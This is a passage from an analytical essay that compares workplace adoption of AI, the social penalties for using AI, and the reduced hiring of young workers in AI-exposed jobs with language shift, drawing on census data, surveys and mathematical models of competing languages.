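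Mimecast also raffled off AirPods to people who signed up early for training, and it gives bigger AI allowances to those with higher certificates. It thus combines incentives with something close to exclusion. Seamans advised other companies not to prescribe how staff should apply AI, so employees there may keep some freedom over which tasks they delegate. This is one firm's policy, described by the executive who promotes it, and it doesn't show how common such policies are. Stoller does note a shift within the year from companies paying people more for using AI to companies grading them on it.

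Hiring can put the same pressure on people without any policy. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) asked 1,725 people with hiring experience to choose whom to interview from pairs of invented CVs. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Recruiters had to choose one of the two, so the other candidate's chance fell by the same amount. The advantage was smaller for graphic designers, because recruiters for design jobs were more sceptical of AI, and larger among recruiters who often used AI themselves. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the work, and the choices had no real consequences for the recruiters. Still, the study suggests that applicants can be at a disadvantage for not using AI before any employer requires it.

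Many workers use AI without being told to. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs and 47% said their organisation had adopted it, according to Gallup figures in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). At least 5% of workers therefore used AI without knowing of any adoption by their employer. The real share is surely larger, because O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *As AI use increases at work, many employees still choose not to*, describe a sizeable group who decline to use it. An employer may also provide AI tools without asking anyone to use them. Gallup took a similar gap in an earlier round of the survey, covered by HR Dive, as a sign that some employees were using personal tools or did not know their employer's plans.

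Managers still seem to have a large influence on whether employees use AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that employees whose managers actively support AI are nearly twice as likely to use it often, and calls this support the strongest driver of adoption. But managers may encourage AI mainly in jobs where it is useful, which could explain part of the link. In August 2026 only 16% of US employees used AI daily, so working without it was still normal for most people.

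Most of this pressure to adopt AI falls between incentive and exclusion, close to what the immigrant families faced and far from what happened in the boarding schools. The comparison depends on whether people who refuse AI lose more as others adopt it, as happened to the last translator. Records from one company and one hiring experiment are too little evidence to settle that.

### Does using AI raise or lower a person's standing?

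In Oberwart, people moved towards German partly because speaking it carried prestige. Several experiments have found that using AI at work instead makes people look worse to others. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), an earlier summary of the research by the same researchers, found that observers rated AI users as lazier, less diligent and less competent than people who got help from other sources or had no help. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

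The penalty can also cost people money and change how they work. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Penalty*, found across 13 studies that participants paid workers less if they had used AI, including gig workers who received real payments. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers relied less on AI recommendations when others could see them doing so, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers who evaluated others treated three additional uses of AI advice as slightly worse than one wrong answer. People avoided AI in public even though it helped them, much as speakers avoided the stigmatised language.

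The stigma seems to depend on who is judging. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the author was labeled as having used AI and whether the author was labeled as junior or senior. The AI label did not detectably change ratings of the code or its author. The junior label lowered both, although the code was the same. Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company where only 41% had adopted AI. Reviewers there rated AI-assisted engineers 9% less competent, but nearly all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

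Some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the AI label, which was part of a short message and not highlighted. At least some noticed it, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code labelled as AI-assisted and in 7 of 236 on the rest. The sample was large enough to detect a penalty of the size found in China, so the two workplaces probably differ. It is less certain that the penalty will fade everywhere as AI spreads. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI. The effect was weaker but still present among evaluators who liked technology.

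Some evidence suggests that the stigma can reverse. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, from the software company Atlassian, found that colleagues judged people who disclosed AI use as lazier, but that this effect almost disappeared in companies that celebrate AI. In those companies, colleagues rated AI users as more efficient than people who did not mention using it. Atlassian sells software to such companies, so the finding needs independent confirmation. Together with the hiring experiment and the reviews at Mimecast, it fits a pattern in which people are judged badly for departing from what most of those around them do, whether that means using AI or not using it. But these studies cover different groups, and nobody has yet followed one workplace as AI use went from rare to common.

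### What people say they want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar result from February, when 63% said "too quickly".

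The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe. Most still expected superhuman AI to be built. This resembles the attitude of parents who regret the loss of a language but assume it will disappear.

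People are using AI more, but their attitudes toward it have not improved. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it at work fell from 58% to 45%. Gallup's later figure for daily use is lower, so the level depends on how pollsters ask and whom they ask. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026 and 9% were more excited than concerned, compared with 50% and 10% a year earlier.

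Attitudes toward AI are somewhat related to use. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 46% of people who did not use AI viewed it negatively and 11% positively. Among heavy users the figures were 34% and 23%, so they too were more often negative than positive. Familiarity may make people more favourable, or people who like AI may use it more.

Ireland has long had a similar gap in the opposite direction. Surveys regularly find that most people there think well of Irish. In the 2022 census, about 40% said they could speak it, but only some 72,000 people, under 2% of the population, spoke it daily outside education. Someone who is glad that Irish exists still has to choose which language to use with a shopkeeper who may not speak it well, and English is easier for both of them. A general survey question about Irish leaves out the effort of speaking it and the person being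 spoken to.

The same applies to AI. In addition, a worker who wants AI to develop more slowly does not slow it down by refusing to use it, and may get a worse review for refusing. People can use AI every day and vote for limits on it without contradicting themselves, just as a parent might speak English to a child and support a Gaelic school. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that people welcome where AI is heading, and the polls give little reason to expect them to stop using it. A more informative survey would ask what people would accept to keep a human in a particular role, such as a higher price for a translation or a longer wait for a doctor, and then check whether they accept it in practice.

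## Population statistics on passing skills to the next generation

Censuses, large surveys and payroll records cover far more people than fieldwork can. Researchers can learn little about motives from these sources, but can use them to estimate what share of each generation learns the previous generation's skills.

### The arithmetic of transmission

Suppose each generation passes its language to a fraction *r* of its children, all families are the same size, and nobody learns the language later in life. The share of people who still speak it after *n* generations is then *r*ⁿ. If *r* is 0.9, 73% speak it after three generations and 35% after ten. If *r* is 0.7, the figures are 34% and 3%. If *r* is 0.4, they are 6% and about 0.01%, or one person in 10,000. The share falls by half in between six and seven generations if *r* is 0.9, and in less than one if *r* is 0.4.

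Large families can hide the loss. If couples have 1.5 times as many children as they need to replace themselves, the number of speakers grows by 5% per generation even when *r* is 0.7, because 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. If they had only enough children to replace themselves, the community would need new learners equal to 30% of each generation to keep the number of speakers constant.

The total number of speakers also stays high for a long time because older speakers live on. In a simple example, a community has 1,000 people in each 20-year age group, from birth to 80, and all of them speak the language. Transmission then drops to *r* and stays there, and each generation is 20 years younger than its parents. The table gives the percentage of speakers in the whole community, then the percentage among people under 20.

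| Years after the drop | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98 / 90 | 93 / 70 | 85 / 40 |
| 40 | 93 / 81 | 80 / 49 | 64 / 16 |
| 60 | 86 / 73 | 63 / 34 | 41 / 6 |
| 80 | 77 / 66 | 44 / 24 | 16 / 3 |

With an *r* of 0.4, 85% of the community still speaks the language after twenty years, though most of the children do not. Even if transmission stopped completely, half the community would still speak it forty years later, all aged 40 or over. Taiap declined similarly in Gapun, where about half the speakers remained thirty years after Kulick found that young children no longer used it.

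### Immigrant languages in California and Australia

Few surveys follow a language as far as the great-grandchildren of the immigrants who brought it. The US census dropped its question about parents' birthplace after 1970, so its data cannot separate the children of immigrants from the grandchildren. To distinguish these generations, Rumbaut, Massey and Bean merged two surveys from Southern California in *Linguistic life expectancies* (2006), with 5,703 respondents, mostly in their twenties and thirties. Rumbaut describes the method and results in detail in *The Evolution of Language Competencies, Preferences and Use Among Immigrants* (2007), a statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives.

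The three sociologists borrowed the life table, which demographers use to calculate life expectancy. They treated a language as born when an immigrant arrived, and as dead in any descendant who did not report speaking it "very well". In a separate calculation, they counted it as dead in anyone who preferred to speak English at home. They counted in half-generations, so a person with one immigrant parent and one US-born parent belongs to generation 2.5.

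Among people of Mexican origin, 35% of generation 2.5 spoke Spanish very well, compared with 17% of the third generation and 5% of the fourth. The drop from the third generation to the fourth corresponds to an *r* of about 0.3. On average, fluent Spanish lasted 3.1 generations in these families, but the preference for speaking it at home lasted only 2.0. Many people could therefore still speak Spanish fluently after English had become the language of their homes. The languages of Filipino immigrants disappeared fastest, after 1.6 generations measured by fluency and 1.3 measured by preference.

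Some of these figures are based on very few people. The 17%, for example, is about eight of the 48 people of Mexican origin in the sample's full third generation. Most Asian groups had arrived too recently to have adult grandchildren, so the researchers estimated figures for their later generations by extrapolating the decline. The fourth-generation respondents were not descendants of the second-generation respondents. Their families had come to the United States decades earlier, when schools stigmatised Spanish more, and Rumbaut acknowledges that today's immigrants may keep the language longer.

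A snapshot like this also cannot show whether young people return to the family language as they grow up, a question that Li's study of Tyneside left open. Rumbaut has better evidence from a survey that followed 3,071 children of immigrants in San Diego and South Florida from about age 14 to 24. The share who said they spoke their parents' language very well rose from 33% at 14 to 46% at 24. But the share who preferred English had already risen from 75% to 89% by age 17 or 18, and they were unlikely to speak their parents' language with their own children.

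The number of people in the United States who spoke a language other than English at home doubled from 23 million in 1980 to 47 million in 2000. New immigrants arrived faster than the descendants of earlier ones switched to English. The total alone would have suggested that these languages were thriving.

Australia's figures are similar. *Home language use and shift in Australia* (Zhang, Tsung and Qi, 2023) compared the five censuses from 2001 to 2021. The number of people who spoke a language other than English at home rose from 2.9 million to 5.7 million, or from 15% to 22% of the population. The number of Mandarin speakers grew almost fivefold as people arrived from China. The number of Italian speakers, most of whom had come in the decades after the Second World War, fell from 353,000 to 228,000.

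They also calculated shift rates, meaning the share of people from each background who spoke only English at home. In 2016 the rate was 19% for people born in Italy and 73% for people born in Australia to Italian families. The corresponding rates for people of Dutch background were 65% and 95%. The number of people who spoke Vietnamese at home grew by 42% between 2006 and 2016, even though the shift rate in the second generation doubled from 11% to 22%.

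Part of that rise may be due to age, since small children have the lowest shift rates in the second generation and many young Vietnamese Australians grew up and left their parents' homes during those ten years. People could also name only one language other than English on the census form, which had no question about what they spoke at their grandmother's house. For most of the languages Zhang and colleagues studied, their second-generation figures do not support the "positive trend of home language maintenance" they see in Australia, though their totals may give that impression.

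### What predicts that a language is in danger

Immigrants are a special case, since the language they give up usually survives in the country they left. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) looked for general patterns across 6,511 languages, over 90% of those spoken today or in the recent past. They graded each language's endangerment on a seven-level scale, based largely on whether children still learn it, and tested 51 possible predictors, including climate, inequality and official status. Neighbouring and related languages tend to be similar in many ways, so the researchers adjusted for proximity and relatedness to avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly.

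Their best model explains 34% of the variation in endangerment. Languages are in more danger if they have few speakers, many endangered languages around them, more roads nearby, and more years of schooling in the country. Languages that border many others are in less danger, which is surprising if contact causes shift, but people who live among several small languages often learn their neighbours' languages and keep their own. Roads may matter because they connect villages to towns, where a single language dominates trade and government.

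These findings do not prove that building roads or schools endangers languages. The schooling figures are national averages, so a remote valley without a school gets the same value as the capital. Countries with long schooling include the United States and Australia, where settlers had driven many peoples off their land long before most children finished secondary school. Adjusting for region removes only part of this problem. Bromham and colleagues had no consistent worldwide data on massacres, punishment for speaking a language or the removal of children. They warn that present endangerment may partly reflect such events, which today's predictors might not fully capture. The number of speakers is also a problematic predictor, because a language loses speakers after children stop learning it.

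Even a causal link would leave the argument between Mufwene and Leonard unsettled. Schools might weaken a language because teachers punish children for speaking it, or because they prepare children for jobs in another one. The correlation would look the same in either case. (Laws that provide for teaching in minority languages did not go with lower endangerment, perhaps because many governments pass them and then do little.)

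### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

If human skills follow the same pattern as language shift, the total number of people in a profession should hold steady for years after AI arrives, while the number of young people in it falls. This fall should come from fewer people entering, since language shift can happen without existing speakers stopping using the language.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found almost exactly this in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a large language model could take over their tasks.

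Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the most AI-exposed of five occupational groups grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across all occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had matched the growth in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10%.

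The gap is growing, up from 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. It opened mainly because firms hire fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Base pay changed little, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The decline also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic that separate conversations in which its model Claude does a task outright from those in which it helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude commonly did tasks outright, but there was no similar decline where people mostly used it for help. This makes it more likely that AI is at least part of the cause.

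Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) also found fewer people entering junior roles when they compared firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not. They call the pattern "seniority-biased technological change", because the technology replaces the work of beginners and makes experts more useful. This kind of comparison has its own weakness, because a firm that adopts AI may already have been planning to hire fewer juniors.

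### Other reasons for the decline

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. The three economists addressed this objection in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, and again in the August version of their paper. Occupations that suffer most from high rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates left the gap between the most and least exposed groups at 18 percentage points. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. But the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall.

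Employers' correction of overhiring during the pandemic also explains part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022, but the other 17 need a different explanation. The decline is also not limited to technology companies, because the gap barely changes when computer occupations are excluded and shrinks only slightly when technology firms are excluded.

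Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to 9 points. In their sample of firms from 2021 onwards, it fell to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps something else was hurting young graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic. Or perhaps AI is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists wanted to measure. It is impossible to tell which from the payroll data. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result with payroll data.

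The decline is also much smaller in national figures. In a large government survey, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, and the true change could have been zero. The payroll records show a 13-point fall over a comparable period. They cover mostly larger firms and overrepresent exposed occupations, so the national decline is probably smaller than 19%. The economists describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline. The age pattern and the fall in hiring fit failed transmission well, but how much of the decline is due to AI remains uncertain.

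### Students who turn away before the jobs go

Employers are not the only ones who can interrupt transmission. Anticipatory disinvestment by students can begin years before they look for a job.

Enrolment in computing degrees in the United States has recently fallen, though the fall may have causes other than AI. Computing had been one of the fastest-growing fields, and some decline after a boom is normal. Graduate programmes depend heavily on students from abroad, who may have stayed away for reasons such as visas. Students who had seen last year's graduates struggle to find work were also responding to the current job market as well as to predictions about the future. Whatever the cause, the fall will take years to affect the profession, because a student who chose another degree in 2026 would not have started work as a programmer until about 2030.

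A survey could measure expectations more directly, for example by asking young mathematicians whether AI had changed their chance of staying in academic research. Even if most said their chance had fallen, some of them might still stay, and those most worried about AI might be the most willing to respond. Some might mean that they no longer wanted an academic career, and others that they no longer expected to be offered one. Only the first group would resemble the parents in Oberwart who chose German for their children. A follow-up that counted how many had left after two years would be stronger evidence.

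### Why a profession can stop teaching faster than a family

Parents can pass on a language without paying anybody, but juniors learn by doing paid work that AI can take away. Suppose a law firm pays a junior $60,000 a year to draft documents that would otherwise cost it $45,000. Training the junior costs the firm $15,000 a year, which it may accept in order to have an experienced lawyer later. If an AI system can then produce the same drafts for $5,000, the same work by the junior saves the firm only $5,000, and the cost of training rises to $55,000 a year. The firm may stop hiring juniors even if all its partners believe that the profession needs them. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds a formal theory on the idea that beginners' labour offsets the cost of training them, and that automation makes this labour less valuable.

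The example is invented, and the firm could instead pay juniors less, give them different work or let them use the AI system to serve more clients. But families do not face this problem. A Tyneside mother could still offer her daughter fried rice in Chinese at no extra cost, although English made the daughter less likely to answer in Chinese.

Professions can also recover more easily than languages, so the arithmetic at the start of this section applies less fully to them. If a language's speakers raise few children who speak it, those children will in turn raise fewer speakers, and the losses multiply. An experienced lawyer, however, can train several juniors at once, and they need not be the lawyer's own children. A profession that took on too few people for ten years could therefore take on more in the next ten, as long as enough experts remained to teach them and someone was willing to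 pay.

### Which figure gives the earliest warning

A cut in recruitment takes a long time to show in the size of a profession. If people work from 25 to 65 and a fifth fewer enter each year than before, the total falls by 5% after ten years and 10% after twenty, but the number of workers aged 25 to 34 falls by 20% within the first ten years.

The age profile of competent people is therefore a better warning sign than their total number. Suppose two professions each have 10,000 people who can do the work unaided. One has 2,500 in each ten-year age group from 25 to 64. The other has 1,000 in the youngest group, then 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 in the successively older groups. If the number of newcomers stays the same and everyone keeps their skills, the first will still have 10,000 people in ten years and the second will have 7,000.

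Linguists already judge languages by whether the next generation is learning them. Domari, an Indo-European language, has over a quarter of a million speakers, but Bromham and colleagues count it as endangered because parents are not reliably passing it on. Neko and Mato in Papua New Guinea have only hundreds of speakers each and are not endangered. Bromham and colleagues use the term "extinction debt" for languages that adults speak but children do not learn. These languages will lose their last native speakers unless someone intervenes. Bromham and colleagues predict that, without intervention, at least 1,500 languages will fall out of use by the end of the century.

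The nearest equivalent for work is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. It measures employment rather than skill, and a young programmer who has a job may be learning little if an AI system writes all the code. That programmer would count as fully employed, but would resemble the people in Labrador who understood Inuttitut but hardly spoke it. To measure skill, professional bodies would have to test people of different ages without AI and compare each age group with people of the same age in earlier years, because surgeons and judges have always taken a long time to become good. A single round of tests could raise a false alarm, much as a survey of 14-year-olds in San Diego would have underestimated how many would speak their parents' language well at 24.

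## Mathematical models of competing languages

The arithmetic of transmission assumed that each generation passes its language to the same fraction *r* of its children. In practice *r* probably falls as a language loses speakers, because a child has less use for a language that fewer people speak. A small decline could then cause a larger one. Physicists and mathematicians have used equations to work out when this would create a tipping point, and whether two languages can last side by side.

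### The Abrams and Strogatz model

Most mathematical models of competing languages build on a one-page paper in *Nature*, *Modelling the dynamics of language death* by Abrams and Strogatz (2003). Their model divides a population into a share *x* who speak language X and a share 1 − *x* who speak language Y. It assumes that nobody speaks both and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A language attracts more people when it has more speakers and higher status. The status of X is a number *s* between 0 and 1, and the status of Y is 1 − *s*.

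In a given period, each speaker of Y switches to X with probability c s x^a, and each speaker of X switches to Y with probability c (1 − s)(1 − x)^a. Multiplying each probability by the share of people who could make that switch, and subtracting those who leave X from those who join it, gives the rate at which X grows:

dx/dt = c [(1 − x) s x^a − x (1 − s)(1 − x)^a]

The constant *c* only sets the speed of the shift. The exponent *a* determines how strongly people respond to the number of speakers. If *a* is 1, a language with twice as many speakers attracts people twice as strongly. If *a* is 1.31, it attracts them about two and a half times as strongly, so small languages are at an extra disadvantage.

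Suppose X has the higher status, with *s* = 0.6, *a* = 1.31 and *c* = 0.1 per year. If 10% of people speak X, about 0.26% of the population joins it in a year and 0.35% leaves, so X shrinks despite its status. If 30% speak it, 0.87% joins and 0.75% leaves, so it grows. Somewhere in between, the two flows are equal:

(1 − x) s x^a = x (1 − s)(1 − x)^a

Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) leaves s x^(a−1) = (1 − s)(1 − x)^(a−1), and rearranging gives the balance point:

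x/(1 − x) = ((1 − s)/s)^(1/(a−1))

The table shows the share of speakers above which X takes over. Abrams and Strogatz estimated an average *a* of 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across regions, so the outer columns show this share when *a* is one standard deviation below or above the average.

| Status of X | *a* = 1.06 | *a* = 1.31 | *a* = 1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
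| 0.6 | 0.1% | 21% | 33% |
| 0.7 | practically 0% | 6% | 18% |

The higher a newcomer's status, the fewer speakers it needs before it displaces the older language. In the middle column, a newcomer with 10% of the speakers would die out at a status of 0.6 and take over at 0.7. If people come to think better of the newcomer, the older language can therefore pass its tipping point before anyone has switched. The balance point depends heavily on *a*, so the values of 21% and 6% are only rough illustrations.

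The model has a tipping point only if *a* is above 1. The number of people joining X for each person leaving it is (s/(1 − s)) × (x/(1 − x))^(a−1). If *a* is above 1, this ratio rises with *x*, so a language past the balance point keeps gaining speakers. If *a* is 1, the ratio is always s/(1 − s), and the language with higher status wins from any starting share. If *a* is below 1, the ratio falls as *x* grows, so the shares return to the balance point and both languages survive.

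### The fit to real languages

Abrams and Strogatz collected figures on the number of speakers in 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. For each region they fitted *c*, *s*, *a* and the starting share to the data. Their published curves follow the decline of Gaelic, Welsh and Quechua well. They were surprised to find *a* roughly constant across cultures. Before fitting any data, they had concluded from the model's general assumptions that two competing languages cannot coexist stably. In the fitted equation, this is true only if *a* is at least 1. They knew that bilingual societies exist, but argued that most had formed from two groups who lived apart and had only recently begun to mix.

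A good fit is limited evidence for the model, because a model with four adjustable parameters can match almost any smooth decline. The data were also sparse. Where only one recent census was available, Abrams and Strogatz used speakers' ages to estimate how widely the language was spoken in earlier decades. They reconstructed part of the history of Quechua from the share of Catholic masses offered in it.

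Isern and Fort (2014), in *Language extinction and linguistic fronts*, examined what the fitted values would mean outside the range of the data. For Quechua in Huánuco, Peru, *a* is 1.98 and the status of Spanish is 0.74, which puts the balance point at about 25% Spanish speakers. Spanish speakers should therefore have been switching to Quechua wherever more than 75% of people spoke it, which would have prevented the decline the model was supposed to explain. For Wales as a whole, *a* is 0.92 and the status of English is 0.57. An *a* below 1 means that both languages survive, here with about 3% of the population speaking Welsh. English speakers would start learning Welsh once it had almost disappeared, which Isern and Fort consider historically unreasonable without segregation or a language policy.

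These two cases also weaken the claim that *a* is roughly constant. The average of 1.31 is only 1.2 standard deviations above 1, so *a* was probably below 1 in several of the 42 regions, as it was in Wales. The model has no tipping point where *a* is below 1.

Isern and Fort proposed a simpler equation in which people only ever switch to the high-status language. If *p* is the share of people who speak only that language, then

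dp/dt = g p^m (1 − p)^n

where *g* sets the speed and *m* and *n* are at least 1. The right-hand side is never negative, so *p* rises until it reaches 1. They fitted this equation to the four published series, and its errors were never larger than those of the original model, which has the same number of parameters. It also gave a reasonable estimate of how fast the Welsh-speaking area shrank. With values from Monmouthshire, the language border retreats by 0.56 to 0.64 km a year, while maps suggest 0.3 to 0.6 km.

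The one-way equation has no tipping point. Whatever its starting share of speakers, the low-status language disappears once anyone has switched. But the equation fits the same records as well as one that usually has a tipping point. Researchers cannot use records of decline to distinguish between the two equations, because these records include no cases in which the weaker language had enough speakers to prevail. To find a tipping point, they would need to start similar groups on either side of it, which they have done in laboratories with invented conventions but not with languages.

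The assumption that nobody learns the low-status language does not always hold. Norman rulers, for example, took up English. Isern and Fort meant the assumption for places without effective language policies. They acknowledge that Welsh stabilised after the 1970s, when policies raised its status.

### Models in which both languages last

*Learning thresholds lead to stable language coexistence* (Tamm, Heinsalu and colleagues, 2024) tested another implication of the Abrams and Strogatz model. If *a* is at least 1, a declining language should lose a growing percentage of its speakers each year, because they meet more and more speakers of the other language and attract fewer in return. But census figures for Welsh in Wales and Swedish in Finland show the decline slowing down.

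They reason that people can learn a language through everyday contact only if they meet its speakers often enough, so they added a minimum share of speakers, below which nobody picks a language up. In one of their examples, language X has a status of 0.3 and the minimum for both languages is 20%. The languages coexist if X starts anywhere between two tipping points, 20% and 80%, and X then settles at 30%. At that level, the 70% who speak Y switch at a relative rate of 0.3 and the 30% who speak X switch at a rate of 0.7, so the two flows are equal. Below 20%, X can no longer gain speakers and dies out. If the minimum is 35% instead, X cannot settle at 30%, and it dies out unless it starts above 65%.

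A simpler explanation for the slower decline of Welsh might be that schools in Wales teach it to many children from English-speaking homes, so it can gain speakers through policy as well as through chance encounters. Welsh may not have settled at a stable level either, since the share of people who told the census they spoke it fell from 21% in 2001 to 18% in 2021.

Other models allow people to speak both languages. Abrams and Strogatz left bilinguals out of their equation but counted them in their data as speakers of the minority language. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (Seoane and Mira, 2017) reviews work by Mira and colleagues in which some people who take up a new language keep their old one. The more similar the two languages are, the more people do so, and if enough do, both languages can survive without their speakers living in separate areas. *Identity-Based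 Language Shift Modeling* (2025) describes a "diglossia model", which assumes that some people who speak only one language become bilingual regardless of how many people speak the other, as they might if each language had its own domains. Kandler, Unger and Steele applied a model of this kind to Gaelic.

Adding bilinguals to a model does not guarantee that both languages survive, because the outcome depends on which language they use and which they pass on to their children. *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (Louf, Sánchez and Ramasco, 2022) describes a model in which adults can learn a second language but never forget their first. A language is lost only when a bilingual person's child learns just the other one. When the two languages have equal status, one disappears if adults learn slowly, but both survive if adults learn two and a half times as fast, and about half the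 population is then bilingual. A language with somewhat lower status can survive even after no one speaks only that language, if bilinguals prefer to use it.

Louf and colleagues also simulated Belgium, where Dutch and French speakers mostly live on either side of a clear boundary. They gradually made the other language easier to learn until bilinguals spread across the country, then returned the ease of learning to its original level. A boundary formed again, but in the countryside rather than around Brussels, so reversing the change in learning did not restore the original boundary. In the model, easier learning can also endanger a language, because bilingualism may spread enough to break up the boundary that protected both languages but not enough to keep both alive.

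Preferences can also differ from status across a whole population. In *Modeling language ideologies for the dynamics of languages in contact*, Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2023) gave each person a fixed preference for either a prestigious standard language or a local one, regardless of which they currently speak. People switch more readily to the language they prefer. Suppose the pull of the standard on those who prefer it is 0.8 and the pull of the local language on those who prefer it is 0.6. By their formula, both languages survive if between 10% and 40% of people prefer the standard. If 45% prefer it, everyone ends up speaking it, including the 55% who prefer the local one. A community can therefore stop using a language that most of its members prefer. Some villagers in Gapun may also have preferred the language they stopped using.

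### What the Gaelic figures add

Most of these studies report a single best value for each parameter, without showing how uncertain it is. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian parametric estimation shows the effects of social prestige and bilingualism*, estimated ranges of plausible parameter values for six cases of competition between two languages. One case was Gaelic and English from 1891 to 1971 in Sutherland, the county where Dorian studied the fishing villages.

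Yang and colleagues estimated the prestige of English at 0.97 and that of Gaelic at 0.79, on a scale where the two need not add up to 1. Gaelic-only speakers became English-only speakers at about 1.1% a year, roughly twelve times the rate in the other direction. When they removed bilinguals from the equations, the rate from Gaelic to English rose to 15% a year. They concluded that bilinguals had slowed the loss of Gaelic.

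That conclusion is doubtful, because the simpler version still includes Sutherland's bilinguals, counting half of them as Gaelic speakers and half as English speakers. All change then has to appear as a direct switch between the two languages, so the estimated rate of direct switching is likely to rise whatever bilinguals really did. Few people in Sutherland spoke only Gaelic in this period, so the future of the language depended on whether bilingual parents spoke it to their children.

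This method also gives only weak evidence that English had more prestige. The data favoured unequal over equal prestige by a factor of 2.7, which is barely worth mentioning on the usual scale for such comparisons. Dorian's fieldwork is much stronger evidence on that point. The model also assumes constant rates over the eighty years, so it could not have detected the sudden "tip" she described.

The results for Spanish in the United States show how such a model can mislead. Multiplying the estimated switching rate by the estimated prestige implies that over 1% of people who spoke only English became speakers of only Spanish every year. This figure more likely reflects immigration than policies that encouraged people to learn Spanish, which is the explanation Yang and colleagues suggest. Their equations have no term for immigrants who arrive speaking only Spanish, so the model counts them as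 people who switched from English.

### Who people talk to in Carinthia

Apart from the Belgian simulation and the estimate of the Welsh border, all the models so far treat a country or region as one well-mixed population. But a language spoken by 5% of a country can be the normal language of a valley. In *Quantifying the driving factors for language shift in a bilingual region*, Prochazka and Vogl (2017) took this into account using detailed censuses of southern Carinthia in Austria, where many people once spoke Slovenian and most now speak German. They divided the area into one-kilometre squares and used figures from about 1,500 hamlets, villages and towns for 1880 to 1910 and 1971 to 2001.

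In their model, the chance that someone speaks Slovenian next year depends on how many people speak it this year in the same square and in nearby squares, whose influence shrinks quickly with distance. With the values they fitted to the earlier period, 100 German speakers a kilometre away have as much influence as about nine in the same square. For Slovenian, the figure is about six. At two kilometres, the influence of either language is close to zero.

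This simple model reproduced the changes in both periods reasonably well. Prochazka and Vogl then added other local conditions to see whether the fit improved. Bilingual schools made very little difference between 1880 and 1910, and the language of the parish made little difference in either period. In towns, however, Slovenian declined slightly faster than the model predicted in the earlier period but did better than predicted in the later one, perhaps because cultural clubs and language associations were based there.

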